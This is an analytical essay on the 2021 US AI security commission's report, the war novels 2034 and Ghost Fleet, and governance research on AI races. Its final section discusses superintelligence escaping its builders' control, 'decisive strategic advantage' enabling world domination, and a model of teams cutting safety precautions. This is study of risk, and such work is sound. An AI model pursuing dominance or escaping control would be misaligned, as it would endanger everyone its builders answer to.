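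The commissioners concluded from this that the government had to organise to win. They wrote in the draft that American technology companies compete for market share and do not act for the state, so even the largest could not be expected to match China's resources. Washington made speeches about AI leadership but spent little. Federal spending on research of all kinds had fallen from more than 2 per cent of GDP at its peak in the 1970s to 0.7 per cent in 2018. The commissioners asked for a mixture of public and private effort, and said they did not want a state-directed economy or a five-year plan.

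The commission was less clear about what it meant by winning. It wrote of winning "the AI era", but most of its targets were about staying ahead. A country that is ahead can always fall behind later, so it would never reach a point where it could stop competing.

### The recommendations

| Area | What the commissioners asked for |
|---|---|
| Armed forces and intelligence agencies | "AI-ready" by 2025 |
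| Civilian AI research | $32 billion a year by 2026 |
| Chip manufacturing | About $35 billion to revive it in the United States |
| Chip technology | A lead over China of at least two generations |
| Export controls | With allies, tighter limits on equipment for making advanced chips |
| White House | A Technology Competitiveness Council under the vice president |

To become "AI-ready", the Pentagon was to build shared digital infrastructure, train its staff, buy technology faster, get rid of weapons suited to an older kind of war, and work out how it would fight with AI. The commissioners thought the intelligence agencies had the most to gain from AI and should aim to automate many tasks fully by 2030, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*.

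The commissioners wanted civilian spending on AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. If the first doubling came in 2022, spending would have to double five times from about $1 billion. Schmidt and Work described $40 billion for AI research as "a modest down payment" and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending in the coming years. They compared this with the interstate highways, which Schmidt had also brought up in 2017. Congress committed $10 billion to the highways in 1956, or $96 billion in 2021 money.

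Part of the research money would pay for cloud computing and large public datasets, so that universities and small companies could work on problems that only the biggest companies could otherwise afford to work on. The commissioners also wanted to triple the number of national AI research institutes.

NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context* called talent "the most essential requirement", because people create and manage everything else, and the commissioners did not think money was the main obstacle. Lee would have put data first. The commissioners proposed an academy to train civil servants in digital skills, with "the same seriousness of purpose" as the training of military officers, and a civilian reserve of experts from industry and universities. They also wanted more visas and green cards for skilled foreigners, but they wanted tighter visa vetting to stop research from leaking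 to China, and many of the students they hoped to attract would be among those most affected.

The vice president would chair the new council because no existing White House body could settle conflicts between security, economic and scientific aims. The National Security Council handled security, the National Economic Council handled the economy, and a science office handled science. A president who wanted to restrict chip exports, for example, would have to weigh the gain to security against the loss to the economy.

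Many of these proposals fall outside a defence ministry's usual work. The commissioners asked the government to treat patent policy as a national security priority. They also proposed a second National Defense Education Act (the first followed Sputnik) to improve schools and pay for fellowships. Scholars of international relations call this securitisation, which means treating a matter as one of national security, to be handled by the state's security institutions. Securitisation can bring schools funding that Congress would not otherwise approve, but it also makes it harder to debate schools or Chinese students on any other grounds.

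The think tank CNAS, where Schmidt had given his 2017 speech, welcomed the commission's plan in *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). CNAS saw the plan as the start of a national strategy for technology in general and expected it to shape the government's AI policy for years.

### The 110 miles between China and Taiwan

Part of the report's argument was about geography. AI runs on advanced chips, and the United States no longer made the most sophisticated ones. Schmidt and Work wrote that a single plant produced the vast majority of them, "separated by just 110 miles of water from our principal strategic competitor". The plant was in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory.

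The commission worried that the US supply of advanced chips could be cut. A recent shortage of much simpler chips had cost one American car company an estimated $2.5 billion, and the commission reasoned that a blockade would cost far more and also endanger national security. By comparison, it argued, spending $35 billion on factories in the US "should be an easy decision".

Work made a stronger claim when the commission presented the report. He said the United States was two generations ahead of China in advanced hardware, a generation being one step in shrinking the circuits on a chip. But he said it was "110 miles away from going two generations ahead to maybe two generations behind", referring to what would happen if China absorbed Taiwan. The consulting firm WestExec reproduced the remarks.

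These are different dangers, and the first is much better supported. The United States would lose its supply if a war, a blockade or an earthquake stopped production in Taiwan, whoever controlled the island afterwards. The letter simplifies by speaking of one plant, but the draft's figures still show a heavy dependence on a small region. The draft cites a forecast that Taiwan, China and South Korea together would soon make 90 per cent of high-volume advanced chips, and a Pentagon estimate that the American share of all chipmaking would fall from 40 per cent in the 1990s to 8 per cent by 2022.

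Work's version depends on China capturing the factories and keeping them running. The factories use machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, and these machines need spare parts and maintenance from the companies that made them. The commission's own plan for export controls relied on China being unable to replace such machines. So China might gain much less than the United States lost.

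His remark shows how odd the American lead was. If the United States no longer made the best chips, its two-generation lead consisted largely of American designs and American companies' access to a factory in Taiwan. The commissioners wanted the United States to manufacture such chips at home.

The commissioners also wanted to slow China down. In the chapter on protecting technology, NSCAI recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan refuse by default to license exports to China of advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light. The Dutch company ASML could no longer sell China the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet light, because the Dutch government had let the export licence lapse in 2019 under American pressure. The commissioners now wanted to add the older immersion machines, which print through a thin layer of water. Van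 Gerven explained in *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China* that the restrictions would cover equipment able to make chips at 16 nanometres or below. In 2021 the best factories were making 5-nanometre chips, so this would have held China well behind the frontier.

The commissioners proposed a narrower restriction on the chips themselves, stopping exports of high-end AI chips for uses that violate human rights. The US government went further from October 2022. The commissioners did not expect controls alone to win the contest. The first principle they drafted for a presidential order, in NSCAI's *Technology Protection* (2021), was that controls would not replace investment and innovation.

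### What the commissioners did not want

The commissioners wrote that the race for AI supremacy was "not like the space race to the moon". The summary gives the reason that AI is not a single technology. The draft gives another reason, which is that the Soviet and American space programmes worked in "parallel lanes", with separate research and hardly any trade, while China and the United States shared researchers, investors, suppliers and customers. Many Chinese AI companies had laboratories in the United States, and Chinese researchers published work that Americans used.

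For this reason the commissioners rejected a full separation of the two countries' technology industries, which they thought would be costly for Americans. They proposed "targeted disentanglement", in which the United States would cut ties only in sectors that mattered to security. Among the problems they listed was how to keep an advantage in hardware without suffocating American chip companies that depended on sales to China.

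They also proposed a regular high-level dialogue with China on science and technology. The two countries would use it to look for joint projects on problems such as climate change and natural disasters, and to raise complaints about particular uses of AI. Schmidt and Work were happy to "race together with partners" towards goals such as vaccines. The aim was still to stay ahead of China. The executive summary leaves out both the science dialogue and the case against separation.

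NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* called on the United States to state publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. AI could still help with early warning, for instance by comparing readings from several sensors to rule out a false alarm.

Nobody could check whether a country was keeping such a promise, but the commissioners thought it would help anyway. They called the situation a prisoner's dilemma and reasoned that each country would have less incentive to hand launch decisions to machines if it believed that the others were not doing so. They were describing what is usually called an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it can trust the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking the agreement even when it is sure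 that the other will keep it, so reassurance doesn't help. Whether an unverifiable promise is worth anything depends on which of these games the nuclear powers are in. The commissioners admitted that a promise would not move leaders who trusted machines more than their own officers to carry out a launch order.

The commissioners also wanted military talks with China, like those the United States already held with Russia on nuclear arms and accidental escalation. For nearly a decade, China had resisted American attempts to start such talks. But Chinese experts had been active in unofficial meetings on military AI over the previous year, which the commissioners took as a sign that Beijing might be interested.

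### AGI in the report

The commission wrote very little about AGI. The draft discusses it in one paragraph of a technical chapter, under the heading "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence". The commissioners said that existing systems had narrow skills, whereas people carry over what they learn from one task to another. They thought more general AI would have an enormous effect on the economy, society and security. But they wrote that "breakthroughs are decades away and in no way guaranteed", and asked only that the United States not shy away from working towards them. The final version of the chapter has the same heading. None of the sixteen chapter summaries in NSCAI's *The Final Report* mentions AGI.

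The report's "must win" referred to using the AI of 2021, and improved versions of it, throughout the economy and the armed forces, rather than being first to build a machine as capable as a person. However, the commissioners warned that AI was hard to forecast, and noted that few people five years earlier would have predicted programs that write almost like humans.

Some of the commissioners changed their minds about AGI within four years. Former leaders of the commission founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank. By January 2025, its *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025) was calling for programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project to win an AGI competition with China.

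### Business interests and secrecy

The commission's 15 members included people from Oracle, Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business, all of which sell cloud computing. Schmidt had run Google. The commissioners wanted the government to pay for researchers' cloud computing, create markets for AI and become a better customer of technology companies.

When reporters asked about bias, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, answered that the commission had consulted academics and civil society groups. He had also abstained from developing its recommendations on relations between government and the private sector. Steve Chien, a commissioner from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, said the country needed everyone, including universities, technology companies, traditional defence contractors and small businesses.

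Chien explained why companies should give advice, but not why they should have so many of the votes. Horvitz was right to abstain, but one abstention does little to offset the business interests of four companies. Those interests don't justify dismissing the whole report, since the dependence on Taiwan was real regardless of who pointed it out. They matter most where the commissioners had to use their own judgement, such as on how much to spend and how urgently.

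The commission was asking the rest of the government to be more open about AI, but the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued it for failing to meet its own legal duties of openness. Defense One reported that a judge ordered the commission to announce its meetings, open them to the public and make its records available.

In their preface, the commissioners said they had been committed to transparency. They had streamed five public sessions, about 15 hours in all, posted more than 700 pages of drafts for comment, and released more than 2,500 pages in answer to freedom of information requests. The drafts let outsiders see how the wording changed. But the preface did not mention the lawsuit, and because of the court order, it is hard to tell how open the commission would have been by choice.

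### The refusal to ban autonomous weapons

The loudest criticism was about weapons that can select and attack targets without a further human decision. Several dozen countries and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wanted an international ban, but the commissioners refused to support one.

The commissioners argued that autonomous weapons can comply with the laws of war if a human commander authorises their use and engineers have designed and tested them properly. They thought the Pentagon's existing procedures were good enough to ensure this, and saw little evidence that America's rivals had anything as rigorous. In the draft they added that autonomous weapons might be more precise and so kill fewer civilians by accident. Robert Work called it a "moral imperative" to explore them, according to a Reuters story carried by Lincoln Daily News, *U.S.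 commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons*. The commissioners expected that any promises from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones", as The Next Web (2021) reported.

Noel Sharkey, a spokesman for the campaign, called the report "shocking and frightening" in the BBC's *Biden urged to back AI weapons to counter China and Russia threats*. He thought it could lead to the spread of weapons that decide whom to kill, and to grave violations of international law. Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, objected instead that the commission's focus on keeping up with Chinese and Russian investment "only serves to encourage arms races". The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* similarly objected that the commissioners used distrust of China and Russia as a reason to race ahead.

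Sharkey and the commissioners disagreed about whether a machine can reliably tell a soldier from a civilian in a real battle. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* noted that human rights and arms control groups doubted it. Testing could in principle settle the question, at least for a particular weapon in a particular setting. Wareham's objection would stand even if the weapons worked perfectly, because each side's preparations would still give the other a reason to prepare.

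Distrust of Russia and China does not fully explain why the commissioners opposed a ban on autonomous weapons. They were willing to ask both countries for a promise about nuclear weapons that nobody could verify, because they thought even that would be stabilising, but they would not ask for a similar promise about autonomous weapons. They seem to have wanted the United States to have autonomous weapons, but not machines that could start a nuclear war. They more or less said so when they wrote that a ban was neither feasible nor currently in American interests.

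The commissioners did ask the Pentagon and the Department of Energy to develop ways of checking that an AI weapon works as intended without revealing its secrets, so that binding limits might become possible later. That would address feasibility but not the question of interests. They also accepted that autonomous weapons had their own dangers, writing that if many countries used them without restraint, a crisis could escalate into an unintended war.

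## Novels of a US–China war and the danger of miscalculation

Eight days after the commissioners submitted their final report, Penguin Press published a novel about the sort of unintended war they had warned of. *2034: A Novel of the Next World War* (2021) is by Elliot Ackerman, a novelist and former Marine, and James Stavridis, a retired admiral who had been NATO's supreme allied commander. In the story, the United States and China start fighting over a fishing boat, and each eventually destroys two of the other's cities with nuclear weapons. Ackerman and Stavridis meant the book as a warning about how leaders could blunder into such a war.

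### How the war starts and escalates

In March 2034, Commodore Sarah Hunt leads three American destroyers through the South China Sea on a freedom-of-navigation patrol, which the US Navy uses to show that it does not accept China's claim to those waters. She comes across a trawler with smoke pouring from its bridge and sends sailors to help. They find advanced communications equipment on board, and Hunt refuses to give the boat back. She thinks the fire was an accident, but Chinese planners placed the trawler there as bait.

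At about the same time, Marine pilot Chris "Wedge" Mitchell loses control of his F-35 near Iran. Someone flies it by remote control to an Iranian airfield, where soldiers take him prisoner. Lin Bao, the Chinese defence attaché in Washington, then phones the White House. He has to tell the Americans that the two incidents are connected, and he offers to exchange the plane and its pilot for the trawler. The two sides fail to agree. The Americans do not know what China can do to their ships, and each government sees itself as the injured party. Lin Bao complains that the US Navy has sailed through Chinese waters for decades and still expects China to appease it.

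China then disables the destroyers' computers and radios and sinks two of the three. Washington responds by sending the whole Seventh Fleet. China uses the same technology to sink 37 of 40 ships, including two aircraft carriers, according to Nelson in *Book Review*. The Americans have now underestimated Chinese technology twice, the second time after seeing it work.

China's leaders also miscalculate in the novel *2034*. A reviewer in The Strategist's *From the bookshelf* (2021) wrote that they respond excessively because they do not know where the American "red lines" are. China also surrounds Taiwan with ships and demands that it accept annexation. Kathryn Urban, in American University's *Book Review of 2034*, noted that China does not expect any of this to lead to nuclear war.

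Russia, which is helping China but has its own aims, then cuts the undersea cables that carry much of America's internet traffic. The power fails across the country, airports close and investors panic. The Americans think China did it (Chan 2021, *2034*). The hashtag #FreeWedge has made the captured pilot a popular cause, which puts pressure on the president, and she is afraid of looking weak. She orders a tactical nuclear strike, one meant for a military target, on the port of Zhanjiang, where the Chinese navy has its headquarters for the South China Sea. Nelson put the death toll from this supposedly limited strike at about 10 million.

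China bombs San Diego and Galveston in return, hoping to deter the Americans from closing in on Taiwan. The Americans instead send aircraft to bomb three more Chinese cities. Each government seems to think that one more attack will make the other stop.

India ends the war. Neither side has realised that India's cyber weapons are as good as China's, and India uses them to sink the Chinese flagship, the aircraft carrier *Zheng He*. India also negotiates, which is easier because a White House adviser has an uncle in the Indian navy. Two of the three cities escape, but Wedge, who is flying again, bombs Shanghai despite attempts to recall the mission. The Americans had torn the electronics out of their aircraft so that nobody could hijack them. Wedge dies, along with about 30 million people in the city.

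At a Carnegie Council (2021) book talk, Stavridis compared this to the First World War and called it "a story of nations sleepwalking into a war". The comparison only partly fits, because the Chinese planners set their trap on purpose but misjudge how far the Americans will go. If a war starts by accident, leaders can phone each other and explain that they meant no harm, but that helps less when one side did. China would have needed to know beforehand what might lead the United States to use nuclear weapons, and the military talks the commission proposed could have given it some idea.

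### Cyber weapons and the absence of AI

*2034* has little AI in it, though it came out amid much talk of an AI race. Neither its writers nor its reviewers describe any AI that makes a decision, fights a battle or moves the plot, and there is no AGI. China wins its battles with cyber attacks, jamming, stealthy ships and false satellite signals that hide its fleet. These weapons disable American computers and radios. People give all the orders, at ordinary human speed. The Russians cut the cables about three months after the first power cut, so the leaders' mistakes do not come from a lack of time.

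The commission had expected AI to shorten decisions from minutes to seconds, and Justin Lynch, who had worked for it, thought the novel missed this. In *The War We Dread*, Lynch and Morrison (2022) wrote that warfare was changing more than *2034* shows, because AI alters how commanders decide as well as whether they can communicate. If they are right, the novel's characters would make the same mistakes with less chance to correct them. The novel itself does not make this argument, and at the Carnegie Council talk, AI came up only as one of several technologies that Stavridis wanted Americans to get better at.

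Ackerman later said that the technology in the first book was cyber. The sequel, *2054* (2024), centres on advanced AI, with governments racing to merge human minds with machines while American politics falls apart. In Carnegie Council's *2054, with Elliot Ackerman and Admiral James Stavridis* (2024), Ackerman called this race "a zero-sum game" because the first nation to succeed would have a vast advantage.

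### What Ackerman and Stavridis wanted

Stavridis called *2034* cautionary fiction and said he hoped it was not a prediction. He wanted readers to picture a war with China and then work backwards to the decisions that could prevent it. His models were Cold War novels and films such as *Dr. Strangelove* and *Fail-Safe*, which he thought had helped to prevent a nuclear war by making people imagine one. Ackerman said investigators had blamed a failure of imagination for Pearl Harbor, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Covid pandemic, and that the book was a way of "inoculating ourselves" against the next disaster.

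They also had particular mistakes in mind. Stavridis, who had worked in the Pentagon and on the National Security Council staff, thought that big decisions often depend on something trivial, such as a mid-level official arriving late and missing a meeting. Ackerman worried that soldiers with superior equipment become complacent. While reporting on the Syrian civil war, he had drunk tea with a former member of al-Qaeda in Iraq, who said his side had beaten the Americans with "stick and stones".

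Stavridis wanted the United States, China and Russia to agree on rules for cyber weapons, as the nuclear powers had done for nuclear weapons. He did not think anybody could defend the roughly 40 billion devices connected to the internet, so he favoured deterrence, in which China would leave the American power grid alone because it knew how the United States would respond. This proposal fits the plot, since nobody in the novel knows what a cyber attack will lead to. Chan doubted that limits on cyber weapons would work, because there is no sensible way to count or measure them. India's secret arsenal in the novel illustrates his point.

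### The reviewers' objections

Most of the complaints were about the weapon that decides the war, which the book never explains. Woodson, in *Book Review*, called it "cyber magic". Conaway (2021), in *Book Review*, called it "just a plot device" to start the escalation. Lynch and Morrison thought that readers who never find out how the attack works may decide that the best defence is to use less technology, when better security might be enough. This is a serious fault in a book for military planners, because they cannot fix a weakness that nobody has described.

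Ackerman and Stavridis also take American weakness for granted. Their narrator considers why the United States does not threaten China with its own cyber attack, and answers that "the only problem was that they couldn't". Urban found this far-fetched. She thought China was better at stealing commercial secrets and influencing public opinion than at getting into military networks. Nagl (2021), in *2034*, liked the book much more but also doubted that American defences would be so easy to surprise. A writer of cautionary fiction is entitled to assume the worst and ask what would follow, but the resulting story is not evidence that American networks are this weak.

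Lynch and Morrison also noted the absence of America's allies, who come up in almost every real discussion of a war with China. Stavridis had left them out deliberately. He said the United States of 2034 has hardly any allies left, and that this was perhaps the darkest part of the book.

Bernstein (2021) objected to the politics of *2034*, writing that every soldier in the book is noble, while the senior civilians are "stupid, ineffectual, or treasonous". He thought this made excuses for a coup. The Strategist's reviewer was milder, but noticed that China's president never appears and that neither leader tries the hotline. These omissions damage the novel's argument more than the caricature does. The worst miscalculation in the story is China's belief that it can sink a fleet and take Taiwan without risking nuclear war. China's political leaders would be responsible for that belief, and readers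 never see them reach it.

Reviewers objected to the nuclear part of the plot for different reasons. Woodson thought the nuclear exchange should have started sooner. He argued that any American government since the 1960s would have treated a loss of contact with its nuclear forces as the start of a nuclear attack and retaliated massively. He was surely too confident, since no president has ever faced such an attack. Conaway thought the exchange should have lasted longer, and that China would never have stopped after losing Shanghai. Lynch and Morrison found it a relief to read about a nuclear war that stays limited, but it also worried them, because they thought somebody would be more likely to try one if enough of the right people came to believe in limited nuclear war.

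Farwell (2022) gave *2034* its most sympathetic review. He thought that people start wars by misreading one another, that technology only changes how they fight, and that arguments about which country has the better weapons had distracted military and political leaders from their own judgement. Most of the objections above do not affect this reading, which requires only that the misunderstandings be believable. Some of them are, since a government under attack could easily blame the wrong country and a president might well be afraid of looking weak. Woodson's best counterexample is the start of the war, when China destroys American warships over a boat. This is odd because Soviet pilots sometimes defected to the West in advanced aircraft, and the two sides settled those incidents without shooting.

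### *Ghost Fleet* and fiction as a planning tool

P. W. Singer, a policy analyst, and August Cole had published a similar story six years earlier. In *Ghost Fleet* (2015), the businessmen and generals who have replaced the Communist Party in China attack the United States in the Pacific with Russian help. According to *Review Ghost Fleet* (2016) in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, the war begins in space and spreads to computer networks, where the attackers switch on malware hidden in the chips of American military hardware. F-35s stop working, the armed forces lose the satellites they rely on, and China occupies Hawaii. The Americans bring old warships out of reserve, the ghost fleet of the title, and win the islands back.

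In both novels the newest American equipment fails first and older machines come to the rescue. But *Ghost Fleet* is mainly about a surprise attack, while *2034* is about two governments that keep misjudging each other. *Ghost Fleet* also explains that its decisive weapon, malware, arrives in chips the Pentagon has bought, so a reader who works there could check where the chips come from. (The commission had a different fear about Taiwan, that the supply of chips would stop.) Lynch and Morrison still preferred *2034*, because it does not end with an American comeback.

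Singer and Cole believed that a well-researched novel could warn people who would never read a report. They gave theirs more than 400 endnotes so that readers could look up the research behind it. Urban quoted Singer's argument that "people are more likely to read an engrossing story than a white paper". He was right, at least inside the armed forces. Foreign Policy's *A Novel About War With China Strikes a Chord at the Pentagon* (2016) reported that by May 2016 *Ghost Fleet* was on recommended reading lists for every branch of the American military. Officers used it in training sessions and seminars, and it featured in White House briefings for National Security Council staff. The newspaper Dawn quoted Admiral Harry Harris as saying that the novel "challenges some sacred assumptions" about the armed forces and their new systems. Stavridis had recommended it as a blueprint for future wars.

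There is more evidence of people recommending *2034* than of people using it. Nagl, who taught at the US Army War College, wrote in the Pentagon's *Joint Force Quarterly* that every American officer should read it, and suggested it for professional development sessions. But Woodson, writing in a US Air Force journal, called it "a flop" as an analysis of China.

All of this is evidence that officers read and discussed these novels. It is much harder to find out whether any officer changed a war plan or checked a shipment of chips as a result.

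### How much a plausible story proves

In *Reviewing 2034*, Petersen, who used to run the CIA's analysis of East Asia, offered a precedent for taking such books seriously. In 1925 the British writer Hector Bywater published *The Great Pacific War*, in which Japan makes a surprise attack on the United States in the Panama Canal Zone. In February 1932 an American admiral, Harry Yarnell, showed during war games how Japan could surprise Pearl Harbor, but his superiors dismissed the result. Yarnell's exercise is better evidence than the novel because he used real ships and aircraft.

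Bywater's novel is famous because Japan did attack, and people have less reason to remember novels about wars that never happened. One of Stavridis's own models was *The Third World War: August 1985*, by the British general John Hackett, and the war it described did not happen. Stavridis would say that books like Hackett's helped to keep the peace, and perhaps they did. But no outcome can count against these warnings if peace is taken as proof that they worked and war as proof that they were right.

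A novel can show that a chain of errors is possible, in more detail than most reports do, but not how likely the chain is. Suppose the war in *2034* requires seven events in sequence, from the trap to the first retaliation, and each has an even chance of happening once the previous one has. The whole chain then has a probability of under 1 per cent. These odds are invented, but any chain of uncertain events becomes less likely as it gets longer, even though each added detail makes the story feel more real. This doesn't mean war is unlikely, because there could be hundreds of other ways for one to start. Stavridis told the Carnegie Council audience it was inarguable that trends were driving the two countries towards war within 10 to 15 years. That was his judgement as an admiral, and the novel's plot is not evidence for it.

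In 2018, the Indonesian politician Prabowo Subianto, who later became president, told supporters that studies abroad had declared that Indonesia would no longer exist by 2030. His source was the novel *Ghost Fleet*, in which Indonesia has fallen apart before the story begins, as Indoleft's *Author of sci-fi novel quoted by Prabowo in fiery campaign speech says* (2018) explained. Cole wrote on Twitter, "Fiction, not prediction right?" According to Tempo's *Prabowo Clarifies Statement of Indonesia No Longer Exist in 2030*, Prabowo replied to his critics that experts in strategic intelligence wrote such scenarios, sometimes as novels. This was close to Singer and Cole's own case for their book. Their research could make the weapons realistic, but it couldn't show whether Indonesia would collapse.

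Readers can also accept the whole story of *2034* and still disagree about what to do. The Strategist's reviewer thought it supported calls for stronger American forces in the region. Nelson thought it should have made readers question the patrols in disputed waters, which the authors seem to have forgotten by the end. Farwell held that the United States must not let China get ahead, but that better weapons bring greater risks. He gave the example of Germany in 1914, whose generals feared they had to act before losing their military superiority. AI governance researchers worry that the same fear could lead to a preventive war.

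## AI governance researchers on why racing is itself the danger

AI governance researchers study how institutions and agreements could make the arrival of advanced AI go well. They worry that countries will take risks to keep a lead, as Germany's generals did in 1914, and that people will also take risks to gain one. Much of the early work came from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, directed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Researchers there agreed with the US security commission that being first could be worth a great deal, and thought this was why a race would be dangerous.

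Lee and the commissioners wrote mostly about the AI of their day, while the Oxford researchers wrote about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The researchers thought a superintelligence built by any country could do catastrophic harm if its builders had not learned to control it.

### How a small lead could become dominance

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead that gives a project advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, quotes this passage. Such a lead is much larger than a first-mover advantage. A company that launches a product first may keep extra customers for a year or two, but a project with a decisive strategic advantage could defeat everyone else even if they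 joined forces.

In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, readers looked for historical examples. One suggested the United States in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs and could have attacked Soviet cities while it built more. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities might not have crippled it. A third recalled Bostrom's point that governments dislike gambling, and doubted that Washington would have accepted an even chance of destruction for an even chance of ruling the world. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, and it is still doubtful that it could have dominated everyone else.

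AI might go further than the bomb because it could help improve itself. If an AI system could take over AI research from people, it could help build a better system, which would do the research even faster. A small lead could then grow very quickly, according to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a think tank paper on how states might respond to superintelligence. The paper adds that there is no finish line where the first country to arrive wins everything. If China's AI always stayed nearly as good as America's, the United States would be unlikely to dominate China.

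The speed of progress matters so much to Bostrom's argument because it determines how much advantage a lead gives. If one project is three months ahead of another and AI capability doubles every year, the leader's system is about 19 per cent better. If capability doubles every week, the leader's system is more than 8,000 times better. These rates are invented, and there is no agreed unit of capability, but they show how a country could be slightly ahead for years without gaining much, then gain a great deal within weeks if progress sped up.

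In Grace's discussion, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast change could lead to dominance, especially if it surprised most of the world, but without such change he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He noted that a billion-dollar project that became 10,000 times more productive would still account for only a modest share of the world's output. He also thought a state was more likely to seize a hugely successful company's assets by force than the company was to seize everyone else's.

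Kokotajlo (2019) summarised the wider objection that sudden jumps in technology are very rare and no single project is likely to innovate more than the rest of the world combined. The leader would always have rivals only slightly behind, and they would form coalitions against it. In the Industrial Revolution, several advanced countries kept one another in check. Kokotajlo nevertheless thought one project could become dominant through gradual progress, and titled his essay *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. In his favour, a leader who keeps its own discoveries secret can still use everybody else's published ones, so it can stay ahead without out-inventing the whole world. But dominating the world takes much more than staying ahead, and a given lead is worth less when progress is slower.

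The dispute matters even to people who think dominance is unlikely, because competitors will take risks to achieve it if they believe they can.

### A model of teams that cut corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used a mathematical model to work out how far competitors would go. It has only a few parts:

- There are n teams trying to build the first powerful AI.
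- Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity.

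A team with an e of 0 does not mind who succeeds, while a team with an e of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The commissioners' view that America "must win" implies a fairly high e, though their report gives no basis for an exact number.

µ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. A team that drops all its precautions gains one point. If µ is 10, teams usually differ by several points in ability, so that point seldom changes who wins, but it often does if µ is 1.

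Armstrong and colleagues then looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could gain by changing only its own. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real state of AI research, since organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. All the teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

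In the second case, each team knows only its own capability, x, and chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1. Stronger teams take more care because they will probably win without cutting corners. The most capable team always wins, so the danger comes from races in which every team is weak.

In the third case, every team knows the others' capabilities, and only the gap between the top two teams matters. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The second team can catch up by setting its own safety lower than the leader's by the size of the gap. It would then expect a payoff of s minus the gap, compared with s × (1 − e) if it lets the leader win. Catching up is therefore worthwhile only if s × e is larger than the gap. To keep the second team from catching up, the leader sets its safety at the gap divided by e, or at 1 if that is smaller.

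### Two teams, worked through

With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, teams that know neither team's capability choose a safety level of 1/2, so the risk of disaster is 1/2. If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half that capability. Capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the higher of the two is 2/3 on average, so the winner's safety averages 1/3 and the risk is 2/3. If the teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead, which averages 1/3, so the risk is again 2/3.

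If e falls to 0.5, teams that know nothing about capabilities choose complete safety, and the risk is 0. With private knowledge, each team sets its safety at its capability divided by 1.5, so the winner's safety averages 4/9 and the risk is 5/9, or about 0.56. With public knowledge, the leader sets its safety at twice its lead, so it is completely safe when its lead is 0.5 or more. That happens a quarter of the time, and the overall risk is about 0.42.

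The last column below shows what the formulas give if enmity stays at 1 but ability matters four times as much.

| What each team knows | µ = 1, e = 1 | µ = 1, e = 0.5 | µ = 4, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Its own capability | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Every team's capability | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

Less enmity makes the race safer in every row. In the last column, knowing about the rival nearly triples the risk. With private knowledge, a race is dangerous only when both teams are weak, while with public knowledge they only need to be close in capability, which is much more common when µ is large. Armstrong and colleagues called this an information hazard and wrote in their abstract that the danger increases the more teams know. They acknowledged in the text that the middle column is an exception, because public knowledge can be safer than private at low enmity.

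Extra teams usually increase the risk. With five teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, the risk is 0.80 if the teams know nothing and 0.83 in the other two cases. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested that groups merge, share discoveries and build trust, and summed up the advice as "Friendly teams make friendly AIs."

### Does a bigger lead buy safety?

The result for public knowledge is the formal origin of what became a very influential claim, that a bigger lead allows more caution. At e = 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90 per cent chance of disaster. A leader that is 0.5 ahead lowers the chance to 50 per cent.

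In an article on openness in AI research, Bostrom (2017) made the same argument in words. If a way of controlling an AI takes six months of extra work after the rest of the system is finished, a developer with a year's lead can do the work and still be first, but one with a month's lead has to choose between safety and winning. Some precautions might also make the AI worse, for example by making it run a hundred times more slowly, and only a developer with time to spare could accept that. Bostrom added that in a large group of close competitors, at least one would probably go ahead without safeguards. If ten competitors each independently had a 10 per cent chance of being that reckless, there would be a 65 per cent chance that at least one was.

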